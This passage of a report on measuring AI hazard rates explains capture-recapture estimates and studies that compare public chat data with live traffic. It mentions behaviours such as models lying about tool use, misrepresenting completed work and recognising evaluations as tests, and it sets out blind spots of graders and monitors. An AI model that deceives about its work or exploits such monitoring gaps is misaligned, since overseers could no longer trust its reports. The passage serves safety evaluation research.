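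User reports can also serve as one of the catches. If 45 of 50 reports were flagged, the formula gives 120 × 50/45, or about 133 hazards, the same total as dividing 120 by the measured recall of 90%. Measuring recall on known positives is therefore the same calculation as capture-recapture and has the same weakness.

### Public conversations as a stand-in for live traffic

Outside researchers rarely have access to a company's traffic, so they may look for hazards in public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested at OpenAI whether public data give similar rates of bad behaviour. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who had agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. The test worked as follows:

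1. Draw about 100,000 conversations at random and remove the last reply from each.
2. Have each of five recent OpenAI models write a new last reply.
3. Have a language model grade every reply for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools.
4. Compare the resulting rates with estimates from at least roughly 200,000 real conversations per model, labelled in the same way.

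Real conversations avoid the artificial look of many tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a model classify transcripts as real traffic or evaluations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones made from earlier OpenAI traffic. Hand-written planted cases might be as easy to recognise as the traditional tests.

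The public data roughly predicted live rates. 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the live rate (1.04 orders of magnitude), and the rates spanned four orders of magnitude. Predicted and live rates correlated at 0.65. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each kind of behaviour, the public and live rankings had an average correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order every time. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, and those from recent OpenAI traffic by 1.75.

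The method's errors were about 37 times larger on the six categories most closely linked to agents than on the others. Those six categories include misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools, which are close to the deception that an agent monitor is supposed to catch. WildChat is mostly short chats, with little of the long, tool-using work in which such behaviour arises.

For chat, the results are moderate evidence that hazards in public conversations resemble those in live traffic, at least in how often they occur. They are not evidence about missed cases, because the same grader labelled both sets. If the grader has the same recall $R_g$ in both sets and makes few false positives, it reports about $R_g$ times the true rate in each, and $R_g$ cancels when the evaluator compares them. A grader that recognised one case in ten would therefore produce the same agreement as one that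 recognised nine in ten. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect and that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning.

Williams and colleagues' live data also excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. A hazard concentrated in those conversations would be missing from the live rates.

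Very rare hazards may not appear in a sample at all. By the 3/n rule used for random audits, a behaviour must occur in about 0.003% of conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. For such cases they suggest stratified sampling, which was described earlier for score bands.

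The hazard in the worked example occurs in 0.02% of conversations, or about 20 in every 100,000. An error of up to a factor of 11 in either direction would put the estimated number of hazardous transcripts between 18 and about 2,200. The detector has already found 120, so the lower figure is impossible, and the upper one would imply a recall of about 5%.
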